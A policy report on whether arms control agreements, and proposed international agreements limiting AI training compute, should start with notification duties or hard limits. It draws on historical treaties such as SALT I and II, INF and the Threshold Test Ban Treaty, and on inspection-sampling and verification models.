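# Notification First or Limits First: The Order of Steps in Arms Control and AI Compute Agreements

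## What are notification duties and hard limits, and why does their order matter?

Arms control is cooperation between rivals over the weapons they might use against each other. Arms control agreements impose two main kinds of obligation. A notification duty requires a party to tell the others about certain events, such as a missile test or a large military exercise. A hard limit caps the number of a given weapon that a party may hold, or bans the weapon entirely. Governments have tried these obligations in several orders over the past century, and researchers now propose similar agreements on the computing power that companies use to train AI models.

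The order matters because each obligation depends on the other. Nobody can tell whether a rival has stayed under a limit without some count of what the rival holds, but the rival may refuse to provide that count until it knows what it will get in return.

### The vocabulary of arms control

Treaties use the basic terms loosely. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that no universal definitions exist and offers its own as a guide. This report mostly follows those definitions.

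A *notification* reports an event shortly before or after it happens. For example, New START, the 2010 US–Russian nuclear treaty, required each side to notify the other whenever a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours (*Chapter 7 Verification Compliance and Enforcement*, 2015).

A *declaration* reports what a party holds and usually where. In the handbook's terms, two or a few parties conduct a *data exchange* when they give each other the same kind of figures at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which came with a memorandum on the numbers and locations of the missiles it covered.

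The *baseline* is the starting figure from which the parties count later changes. UNIDIR gives the example of a treaty with a baseline of 35,000 troops and a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. After one year the army should stand at 31,500. But if the state really had 40,000 soldiers at the start, it could make every cut on schedule and still keep 5,000 uncounted soldiers. Some treaties therefore let the parties negotiate baseline figures or send inspectors to confirm them, while others accept whatever each side declares.

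A *hard limit* is a binding ceiling or prohibition. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so deploying one more would have violated the treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control*, a briefing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Miller (2021) distinguishes quantitative limits like this one from qualitative limits, which restrict types of capability. The INF Treaty set a limit of zero on all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

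*Confidence-building measures* aim to reduce suspicion without limiting weapons. The standard example is the Stockholm agreement of 1986, under which European and North American states gave advance notice of large military exercises and invited observers to them.

In *verification*, parties gather and analyse information to judge whether the others comply. They have two main ways of getting that information. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to count each other's missile launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment. *On-site inspections* are visits by inspectors, who under New START could pick a missile at a base and check how many warheads it carried.

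Declarations raise two further questions, *correctness* and *completeness*. If a state lists three warehouses and describes their contents accurately, its declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state has a fourth. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes on civilian nuclear programmes. According to the IAEA's glossary (2022), the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies those checks to all nuclear material in a non-nuclear state's peaceful activities. Inspectors therefore look for material that a state has left off its list as well as checking the material on it. Completeness is usually harder to check, because inspectors can go straight to a listed warehouse but have to find an unlisted one first.

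### How to count computing power

Developers train an AI model by using a large body of data to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This process, from start to finish, is called a *training run*. It requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures how many operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

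The field has no agreed standard for counting the total computation used to train a model. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Two honest companies could therefore report different figures for the same model, so the parties to an agreement would have to settle on a counting rule before they could compare figures.

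*AI chips* are processors specialised for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

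Proposals for AI agreements set thresholds on the total FLOP used in training. Above a *reporting threshold*, a developer must report a training run or get approval for it. Above a higher, *strict threshold*, the run is forbidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with both. The treaty leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibits anything larger. Some existing models exceed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

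The same draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At half that rate, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in under twelve days. In practice, inspectors would therefore check compliance with a training limit by counting chips and watching what the chips do.

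### Why computing power is a candidate

Data and algorithms also drive AI progress, but people can copy both almost effortlessly, so they are harder to limit by treaty than chips, which are physical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure computing power and that few companies have much of it. A developer can also estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before starting it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, and others can check the figure afterwards. Because training an advanced model costs millions of dollars, a threshold can cover the largest developers without affecting universities and small firms.

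The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced form of chip lithography, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies hold over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone holding about a quarter.

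FLOP is still not a good measure of danger. It is a proxy, and the same amount of compute can produce more capable models as algorithms improve. According to research cited in the law journal article, better algorithms have had roughly the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what had earlier required 1.6 × 10²⁵.

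### Four orders

The historical cases fall into four groups, according to what the parties settled first.

| Order | What the parties do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits without data exchange | Fix a ceiling, and count each other's forces by their own means | SALT I, 1972 |
| Agreed data as a condition for limits | Refuse a ceiling until both sides accept the same figures | NATO–Warsaw Pact talks on troops in Central Europe, 1970s and 1980s |
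| Notification first or alone | Report events, and leave numbers free | Stockholm agreement, 1986 |
| Both in one agreement | Write the ceiling, the declared stock and the checks into one treaty | INF Treaty, 1987 |

SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear missiles, froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It required no data exchange or inspections, because satellites could see missile silos. But Dunn, Baklitskiy and Zhao (2021) observe in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control* that relying on satellites confined agreements to what satellites could verify.

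The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, had an agreed database and twice-yearly notifications but no inspections. The Stockholm agreement set no limits but allowed inspectors onto military territory. The groups differ in whether the parties had to share information before, after or at the same time as they accepted a ceiling.

### The dispute over what should come first

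The argument for requiring data before limits is that nobody can verify a limit on a stock of unknown size. A monitor who watches every new missile leave the factory learns how the arsenal changes but not how large it is. The monitor can confirm that a party has destroyed 500 missiles but not whether 500 or 5,000 remain. Each side will suspect the other of hiding a reserve, and that suspicion alone may wreck the agreement.

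Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, declarations at entry bring most existing chips under control, and detection has to find the chips that parties did not declare.

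The AI Futures Project, a research group whose plan calls for a temporary US–Chinese pause in frontier AI research, according to Semafor, is more optimistic. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, gives the group's estimate that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000, or 200 times the thousand chips whose capability is calculated above.

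Advocates of limits first object that reporting without restraint exposes the honest party. An honest state gives its rival a full list of its sites, while a rival that cheats can hand over a partial list and learn just as much in return. The cheater also need not give up any weapons, since a pure reporting agreement doesn't require anyone to hold less. Tong Zhao, the Chinese co-author in Dunn and colleagues, writes that states which see their rivals as bent on hegemony worry that greater predictability may weaken deterrence and invite aggression. His Russian co-author, Andrey Baklitskiy, writes that support for arms control depends on a belief that some level of verification can detect a violation without revealing military secrets. A party that doubts this has little reason to disclose its holdings for the sake of transparency alone.

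The other half of the objection is that the technology advances while the parties compare figures. Scher and colleagues, who want reporting and limits together, warn that the longer an agreement waits, the more likely it is that chips will spread, the supply chain will become harder to control, and AI will begin to speed up its own development. Any of these could make verification infeasible. An opponent of limits can also use a reporting phase to stall while still complying with the agreement.

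Both arguments have merit, but they depend on different facts. The case for data first is strong only where a rival cannot count the stock without help, so it was weak for silos in 1972. The case for limits first depends on how fast the chance to impose them is closing. It also assumes that a party that will not yet accept a declaration would accept a ceiling, which is far from obvious.

### What "works" means

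An order of steps can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so each case needs four tests: whether the parties reach an agreement, whether they can judge compliance, whether they comply, and whether the agreement lasts.

The second test should not require certainty. Miller describes the traditional American standard of effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

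US–Russian treaties show that an agreement can meet one test of success and fail another. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which was three pages long, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at between 1,700 and 2,200. It had no verification provisions and left the judging of compliance to other treaties. SALT II never entered into force, but its terms were in effect until May 1986. The INF Treaty combined a total ban with data exchanges and inspections, but it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted thirty years with only national technical means for verification.

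A treaty's durability, in particular, may depend more on politics than on design. Zhao notes that officials in some countries think governments first decide to improve relations and then use arms control to carry out that decision. If they are right, a treaty that began with a generous exchange of data may have lasted because its parties were already on better terms, and the exchange was as much a sign of those better terms as a cause of the treaty's durability. A comparison of notification-first and limits-first agreements therefore has to consider the parties' relations when they chose the order.

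## How does the order change what must be verified and who has reason to cheat?

Under a reporting duty, inspectors try to find out whether a state has left anything off its list, while under a limit they check whether it holds too much. Let D be the stock a state has declared, U the stock it holds but has not declared, and C the ceiling. The state breaks a reporting duty if U is above zero and breaks a limit if D + U is above C.

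Suppose the limit, C, is 900 missiles. A state that declares 700 and hides 100 breaks its reporting duty but stays within the limit, because its total is 800. A state that honestly declares 1,000 has met its reporting duty but broken the limit. Where both obligations apply, the difference between C and the declared number, D, determines how thoroughly inspectors must search for hidden missiles to verify the limit. A state that declares 700 can hide up to 200 more and stay within the limit, but if it declares 900, hiding even one breaks both obligations.

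### What counts as proof

A detailed list makes violations easy to prove. Once a state has listed its missiles by serial number, finding one missile with any other number proves a violation. Compliance is much harder to prove, because it requires showing that there are no unlisted missiles anywhere in the country.

If the parties agree on a limit without exchanging lists, seeing one missile doesn't prove a violation, because the treaty may allow that missile. Inspectors have to estimate the whole stock. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, illustrate the problem with aircraft. Inspectors might find 30 at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. They couldn't conclude that there were 120 aircraft, because the same ones might have flown from base to base.

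Their solution was to make one tag for each weapon the treaty allowed and attach the tags to the weapons. Fetter and Garwin's earlier chapter, *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), explains why this helps. A total ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit because one sighting of a banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation. Tags turn a limit into a ban on untagged weapons, so inspectors can check the limit without learning where every weapon is.

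Fetter and Garwin imagine a state with 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 bases that secretly adds 10 per cent more. If it paints duplicate serial numbers on the extra tanks, inspectors who visit two bases a week and check a tenth of the tanks at each have about an even chance of noticing within a year. If each permitted tank carries a tag that nobody can copy, inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of noticing in one visit to one base. But the parties have to agree on the limit before anyone can make the tags, so this method suits agreements that begin with a limit.

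### When the uncertainty is larger than the cut

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and agrees to cut them by 20 per cent. Inspectors watch it destroy 200. If intelligence agencies think the state could be hiding up to 300 more, they would put its total at 1,000 to 1,300 before the cut and 800 to 1,100 after it. The cut is real, but the state may still have more missiles than it first declared.

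Deeper cuts make the problem worse. If the state later reduces its declared stock to 100, the same 300 hidden missiles would be three times its official arsenal. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that fear of large hidden nuclear stocks could hinder reductions beyond START II, a US–Russian treaty of 1993. *Stockpile Declarations* (2003), a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, accordingly treats declarations of warheads and nuclear materials as a necessary basis for verifiable limits.

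However, a declaration only supplies D. It reduces the uncertainty about U only if someone can test whether it is complete. Parties that exchange data first and never test it for completeness still have the 300-missile uncertainty when they start to negotiate a limit, though they can check any missile they later find against the declared list.

### What random inspections can find

Inspectors rarely have the time or permission to visit every site, so they pick some at random. If a state declares N sites, k of them are faulty and inspectors visit n, their chance of finding at least one fault is:

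**1 − (N − k choose n) ÷ (N choose n)**

Here "N choose n" means the number of sets of n sites that inspectors could pick from N. The fraction is the share of those sets that contain no faulty site. With 100 declared sites, 5 faulty and 10 inspected, about 58 per cent of the sets contain no faulty site, so the chance of detection is about 42 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, inspectors would have to visit 37 sites. If only one site were faulty, they would have to visit 90.

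The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they reach it. Researchers at the Asan Institute, a South Korean policy institute, instead assumed a 90 per cent chance of recognising it and applied the calculation to North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, which has about 400 buildings. If five of the buildings concealed violations, inspectors would need to visit 164 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

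Someone also has to choose k, the smallest number of faults the inspection should be designed to detect. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes how the IAEA does this. The agency works out how many declared items a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material (roughly enough for one bomb), then sets the sample size to detect tampering on that scale or larger. Smaller violations are more likely to go undetected.

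The inspected state can also tamper with the population before inspectors draw their sample. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), by the RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher, includes this possibility in a game-theoretic model of inspections. A state can tamper most effectively by leaving a site off the list, because inspectors sample only from declared sites. They have no chance of picking the missing site, whether they visit ten of the listed sites or all 100. *Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) describes an inspector who samples the data that the inspected party has reported. Such a sample can test whether the report is correct, but not whether it is complete.

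To check whether a declaration is complete, inspectors need a list from another source, such as satellite images, intelligence or a map, and that list is usually much longer than the declared one. Researchers at the Asan Institute considered a case in which North Korea had hidden weapons at ten of its estimated 14,000 underground facilities. Inspectors would have to visit about 3,206 facilities for a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the ten, almost twenty times as many visits as at Yongbyon.

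Inspectors can sample territory instead. Fetter and Garwin's 1989 chapter considers 100 illegal mobile missiles scattered around a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a one in five chance of finding any missile there. Four inspections a year would give an 80 per cent chance of discovering the violation within two years. With ten illegal missiles, the chance is only about 15 per cent by the same arithmetic, and it is zero if the state keeps them in a warehouse outside the area.

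*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division for AI. Inspectors have to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing power follow the rules and, separately, that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres. The two tasks require different methods, since a monitoring device attached to a declared chip can't detect a chip in another building.

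### How an expected limit distorts the first declaration

A state that expects a limit to follow has a reason to lie in its first declaration, because that declaration may affect how much it can keep. The best lie depends on the kind of limit it expects. The figures below are derived from the definitions of D, U and C, not from evidence about any real state.

Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles. If it expects every party to cut its declared stock by 20 per cent, it can declare 1,250, so that the cut brings its allowance down to 1,000 and it gives up nothing. If it expects a common ceiling of 800 for all parties, it can declare 800 and hide 200, and it will appear to comply without destroying any missiles.

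| What the state declares | Missiles left after a 20% cut | Missiles left after a common ceiling of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the truth) | 800 | 800 |
| 1,250 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 800, with 200 hidden | 840 | 1,000 |

The table assumes that inspectors count the missiles that remain and that nobody discovers the lie. The second assumption makes overstating look easier than it is, because a state with 1,000 missiles would have to show inspectors 1,250. If inspectors asked to see ten missiles picked at random from its declaration, they would have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one that didn't exist. The state could try to fill the gap with decoys or with obsolete missiles that it hadn't counted in its real total.

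The parties can also remove the incentive to overstate their arsenals by requiring each state to destroy its share of the cut in front of inspectors. A state that had 1,000 missiles but declared 1,250 would have to destroy 250 real ones, leaving it with 750, fewer than if it had told the truth.

Neither remedy works against hiding, because the 200 hidden missiles are not on the list. So a state that expects a common ceiling has reason to hide missiles, and random inspections cannot detect this. A state that expects a percentage cut also gains from hiding missiles, but only a little.

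If the parties settle the limit before they ask for declarations, each state knows exactly which lie would benefit it. If they ask for declarations first, each state has to guess, although it can gain from hiding under either order. Asking for declarations first would remove the motive to hide only if no state expected a limit to follow. Governments that openly present reporting as the first step towards a limit therefore can't count on honest declarations just because the limit hasn't been set yet.

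### When monitoring exposes a state to attack

A state may also hide weapons because it fears what a rival would do with the list. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such fears are the main obstacle to arms control. They point out that a state could remove the danger of secret cheating, which scholars usually blame for failed agreements, by letting its rival look everywhere. What needs explaining, in their view, is why states refuse to do so.

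Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each round the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes an action such as attacking or building up its own arms. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to start arming in secret. If it opens up, the monitoring state is more likely to catch it cheating but may also learn things that would help in a war, such as where to strike.

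For a deal to hold, monitoring first has to be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later rounds, the condition is:

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − e**

- λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one round.
- τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the total value that the two states save by having a deal.
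- G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds rather than being caught and punished.
- e is the cost of trying.

The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and e = 1, the deal holds only if monitors have at least a 62.5 per cent chance of catching an attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

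There is also a maximum, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state would do better to attack with what it has learned than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If openness did not weaken a state militarily, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

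A ban is easier to verify than a limit in one respect, because a single sighting proves a violation. But Coe and Vaynman note that a few secret nuclear weapons would change the balance of power more under a limit of zero than under a limit of 100, so a state capable of building them needs closer monitoring under a ban.

The gap between the minimum and the maximum depends on the weapon. Inspectors have to look harder for something small, quick to build or similar to civilian equipment, and inspections reveal more if they take place on military bases. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, because AI is hard to distinguish from ordinary technology and is part of so many other activities. It argues that a narrower agreement on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a better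 chance.

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To be sure that the programmes had stopped, United Nations inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, whose job included concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins.

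Saddam had good reason to worry. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime, which supports this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is harder to establish, because it assumes that Iraq would have accepted intrusive inspections permanently and that Washington would then have stopped trying to remove Saddam. Iraq is also an extreme case, since few inspected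 states face an inspecting power that is organising a coup.

### What this implies for reporting first

In the model, a state accepts exposure as part of a deal that also spares it an arms race or an attack. A phase of reporting alone would expose the state without providing that protection. Coe and Vaynman don't model such a phase, but their reasoning suggests that states would refuse it or report only harmless information. They observe that states already reveal any fact that strengthens their position, so a compulsory report would mostly add facts that a state would rather keep secret.

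Exposure is also hard to reverse. If a limit collapses, a state can build more weapons, but it cannot take back a list of fixed sites it has given its rival. Reporting-first agreements should therefore be easiest to reach on events such as exercises, and hardest on complete inventories with locations. Limits-first agreements avoid this problem only where each side can count the other's weapons without the other's help. A limit that needs inspections also exposes the state, but the state at least gets a limit on its rival in return.

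The danger also varies from state to state. The National Academies judged in 2005 that the United States could publish its nuclear inventory without a security risk, because its arsenal was so large. It could also do so without a long negotiation. But it would lose bargaining leverage if Russia didn't respond in kind, and the two countries would have no agreed definition of what to declare. For a large power, then, the main risk of reporting first may be lost leverage rather than vulnerability.

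### Ways to reduce the exposure

One answer is *managed access*, in which the host lets inspectors in but controls what they can see. The INF Treaty talks show why this can help. The United States first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections at missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the same inspections on their own territory.

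The Americans later proposed continuous monitoring at a single factory, with a sensor that could identify missiles of the banned type as they left without revealing the design of any other missile. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The two sides reached agreement partly because of this method and partly because Soviet leaders had come to believe that their military's secrecy protected bureaucratic incompetence more than military strength.

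States can also declare totals without locations. This avoids giving a rival a list of targets, but inspectors then have no list of sites from which to draw a sample. To get around this, Fetter and Garwin suggest that a state could give a confidential roster of its tanks to a neutral judge, or to a cryptographic system that does the same job. Inspectors who came across a tank could ask whether it was allowed in that zone and get a yes or no. For warheads, *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revives the "Buddy Tag", which stays separate from the weapon it represents, because a state might not allow anyone to attach a device to a warhead.

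Totals can be sensitive even without locations. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might reveal that stocks of some war materials were dangerously low. Ministers also worried that France, which Britain had promised to defend, would realise that the promise was worth little. A judge who kept everything confidential would solve that problem only if both sides trusted the judge, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not.

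Another approach is to disclose information in stages. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a method for this in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, with North Korea in mind. American plans had called for North Korea to provide a detailed inventory of its weapons and facilities at the start, which would have left the United States with a list of targets if the talks collapsed. The method built on Glaser and Philippe's earlier paper, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), which noted that most states were reluctant to make baseline declarations at all.

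The method uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the file, or find another file that produces the same string. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea. The government writes an entry for every point, stating what, if anything, is there, and adds a random number so that nobody can guess the contents. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly joins the resulting strings in pairs and hashes each pair until one string remains.

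North Korea would publish only that final string. It could later reveal the entry for one site, along with a few of the intermediate strings, and the United States could confirm that the entry was in the original declaration. The other entries would stay secret. Inspectors could then check the declaration one site at a time, at the pace of the political negotiations.

If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could send North Korea the coordinates and ask for proof that the declaration included it. If the site was missing from the declaration, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection. The escrow prevents a state from adding a site to its list after someone has spotted it. But it does not reveal sites that nobody suspects, and a state can still gain by hiding weapons before an expected limit.

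The special inspection also depends on the host's cooperation. Fetter and Garwin warn that a cheating state would sooner delay or refuse an inspection than let inspectors find an untagged weapon. The other side would then have to decide whether a refusal was enough evidence to act on. American officials mistakenly treated Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends that states build the verification system itself in stages, starting with an incomplete system for AI that has the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly if states later find the political will. An incomplete system would expose less at the start, so states might accept it more easily. It would also leave more uncertainty about U, so until the gaps were closed it could support only a limit loose enough to tolerate that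 uncertainty.

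## What happened when limits came without an exchange of data?

Several times in the past half century, states have had arms limits in place without exchanging the data that would have shown who was complying. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, banned germ weapons, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the size of underground nuclear tests. In 2023, Russia stopped reporting on its forces under New START but promised to stay under the treaty's ceilings.

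### SALT I: a freeze that needed no Soviet figures

A land-based missile of the 1970s usually stood in a silo, a concrete shaft tens of metres deep. Building a silo took many months of work in the open, where satellites could see it. By the late 1960s, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence in their counts of Soviet strategic weapons. The Space Review, an online magazine, suggests that this confidence persuaded officials that satellites would spot any new weapon that broke a treaty limit.

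The form of the limit also helped. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains that neither side could start building another fixed launcher for intercontinental missiles. One new excavation would prove a violation, so the two governments didn't have to agree on a total.

Submarine launchers did need numerical limits, because both sides could add more. The United States could go from 656 launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to destroy an older launcher for every one it added. Submarines are built in covered halls, but their missile hatches are visible on deck once they go to sea.

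Soviet negotiators offered no totals, so FAS's history can give only an estimate of the number of Soviet land-based launchers. Many Soviet diplomats didn't know the real number. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington at the time, later told a meeting of former officials that the military kept its weapons secret even from the Foreign Ministry. According to the transcript, held by the National Security Archive, he used American names for Soviet missiles and aircraft in his telegrams because the Russian names were secret. He saw the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the two governments argued over for years, only in a photograph in an American magazine.

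Soviet figures might not have been reliable anyway. When the Soviet Union joined the League of Nations disarmament talks in 1930, Stalin's Politburo decided to lie about the country's military budget. By 1932 it was hiding two-thirds of defence spending under civilian headings, according to a Hoover Institution account that draws on the historian R. W. Davies.

### What the freeze left out

A satellite can photograph the lid of a silo, but the lid looks the same whether the missile below carries one warhead or ten. This mattered in 1972 because the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to send warheads to several targets and which SALT I did not limit.

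American officials considered this an advantage. In briefing notes from May 1972, published by the National Security Archive, White House staff wrote that the agreement interrupted the momentum of Soviet programmes and "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". The freeze also left out bombers, in which the United States led, and mobile land-based missiles. American negotiators had wanted to ban mobile missiles because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet side replied that neither country had any, so a freeze shouldn't apply to them.

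The Soviet Union later built its own MIRVs, and by November 1978 it had 704 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The SALT I freeze permitted all of them. It had stopped both sides from digging silos, but the number of warheads kept rising.

### Disputes over what the satellites saw

Critics in the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking SALT I as well as exploiting its gaps. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reports that in February 1978 the Carter administration sent the Senate a detailed summary of the charges, partly to reassure critics about the talks on a successor agreement.

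One charge dated from 1973, when American analysts noticed new shafts at Soviet missile fields that looked like silos for extra missiles. Soviet delegates said they were underground launch-control posts, and as construction continued the Americans came to agree. In 1976 the Soviet Union sent new submarines to sea before it had dismantled all the old launchers it had agreed to give up in exchange. Soviet officials acknowledged the delay and promised to catch up. The two governments handled both matters in a private joint commission, and more photographs helped in both cases.

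The dispute over missile size was harder to settle. The agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not accept a definition of "heavy". The Soviet Union then put the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the missile it replaced, into existing silos. American critics called this a violation, but the only definition that ruled it out was in a unilateral American statement. Satellites could help to measure the silos, but the two sides had no agreed definition to compare the measurements with.

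By then much of the argument in Washington was about what Soviet missiles could do rather than how many there were. In 1976 an alternative assessment of the intelligence, by a panel called Team B, supported the view that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the outcome of such an attack was so uncertain that the theoretical ability to launch one would probably have brought no political gains. Counting silos could not settle this dispute because it was about the missiles' accuracy and Soviet intentions.

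### SALT II adds an agreed data base

When the two countries signed SALT II in 1979, they attached figures for both arsenals. The table compares those figures, taken from the FAS copy, with the levels in SALT I.

| | US, 1972 | USSR, 1972 | US, Nov. 1978 | USSR, Nov. 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 (US estimate) | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, with MIRVs | not limited | not limited | 550 | 576 |
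| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, with MIRVs | not limited | not limited | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | not limited | not limited | 574 | 156 |

Between the two dates the Soviet Union gave up about 220 land-based launchers and added 210 on submarines, close to the one-for-one replacement that SALT I required. The comparison is rough because the 1,618 figure was an American estimate that included silos still under construction, but it suggests that the Soviet Union stayed within the numerical limit and that the Americans had counted accurately without Soviet help.

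According to FAS, the United States neither needed the new data for verification nor relied on it. The data was meant to ensure that both sides applied the treaty's categories in the same way, which was sensible after the argument over heavy missiles.

Limiting MIRVs without looking inside missiles was harder, so the negotiators agreed on counting rules. Once a state had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried a single warhead. Once a launcher had held or fired such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. Satellites could identify the launchers, and each side could monitor the other's tests by recording *telemetry*, the radio signals a missile sends back in flight. The parties agreed not to encrypt telemetry where encryption would impede verification.

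These rules based the count on something visible instead of something invisible, which led to some overcounting. Where no rule would work, the negotiators used a ban. They prohibited the Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile, because it seemed to share parts with the shorter-range SS-20 and the Americans would have struggled to tell the two apart.

Better data did not protect SALT II from a collapse in relations. The treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers on each side, later to fall to 2,250. The Soviet Union declared 2,504, so it would have had to dismantle 254 to reach the lower ceiling. It never had to, because President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union in 1984 and 1985 of violating its commitment to observe the treaty, and he abandoned the limits in 1986.

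### The 150-kiloton test limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows what happens when a state can detect an event easily but can't measure it precisely. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a *yield*, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons (150,000 tonnes of TNT). Seismometers thousands of kilometres away could easily detect explosions of that size, but working out the yield was harder.

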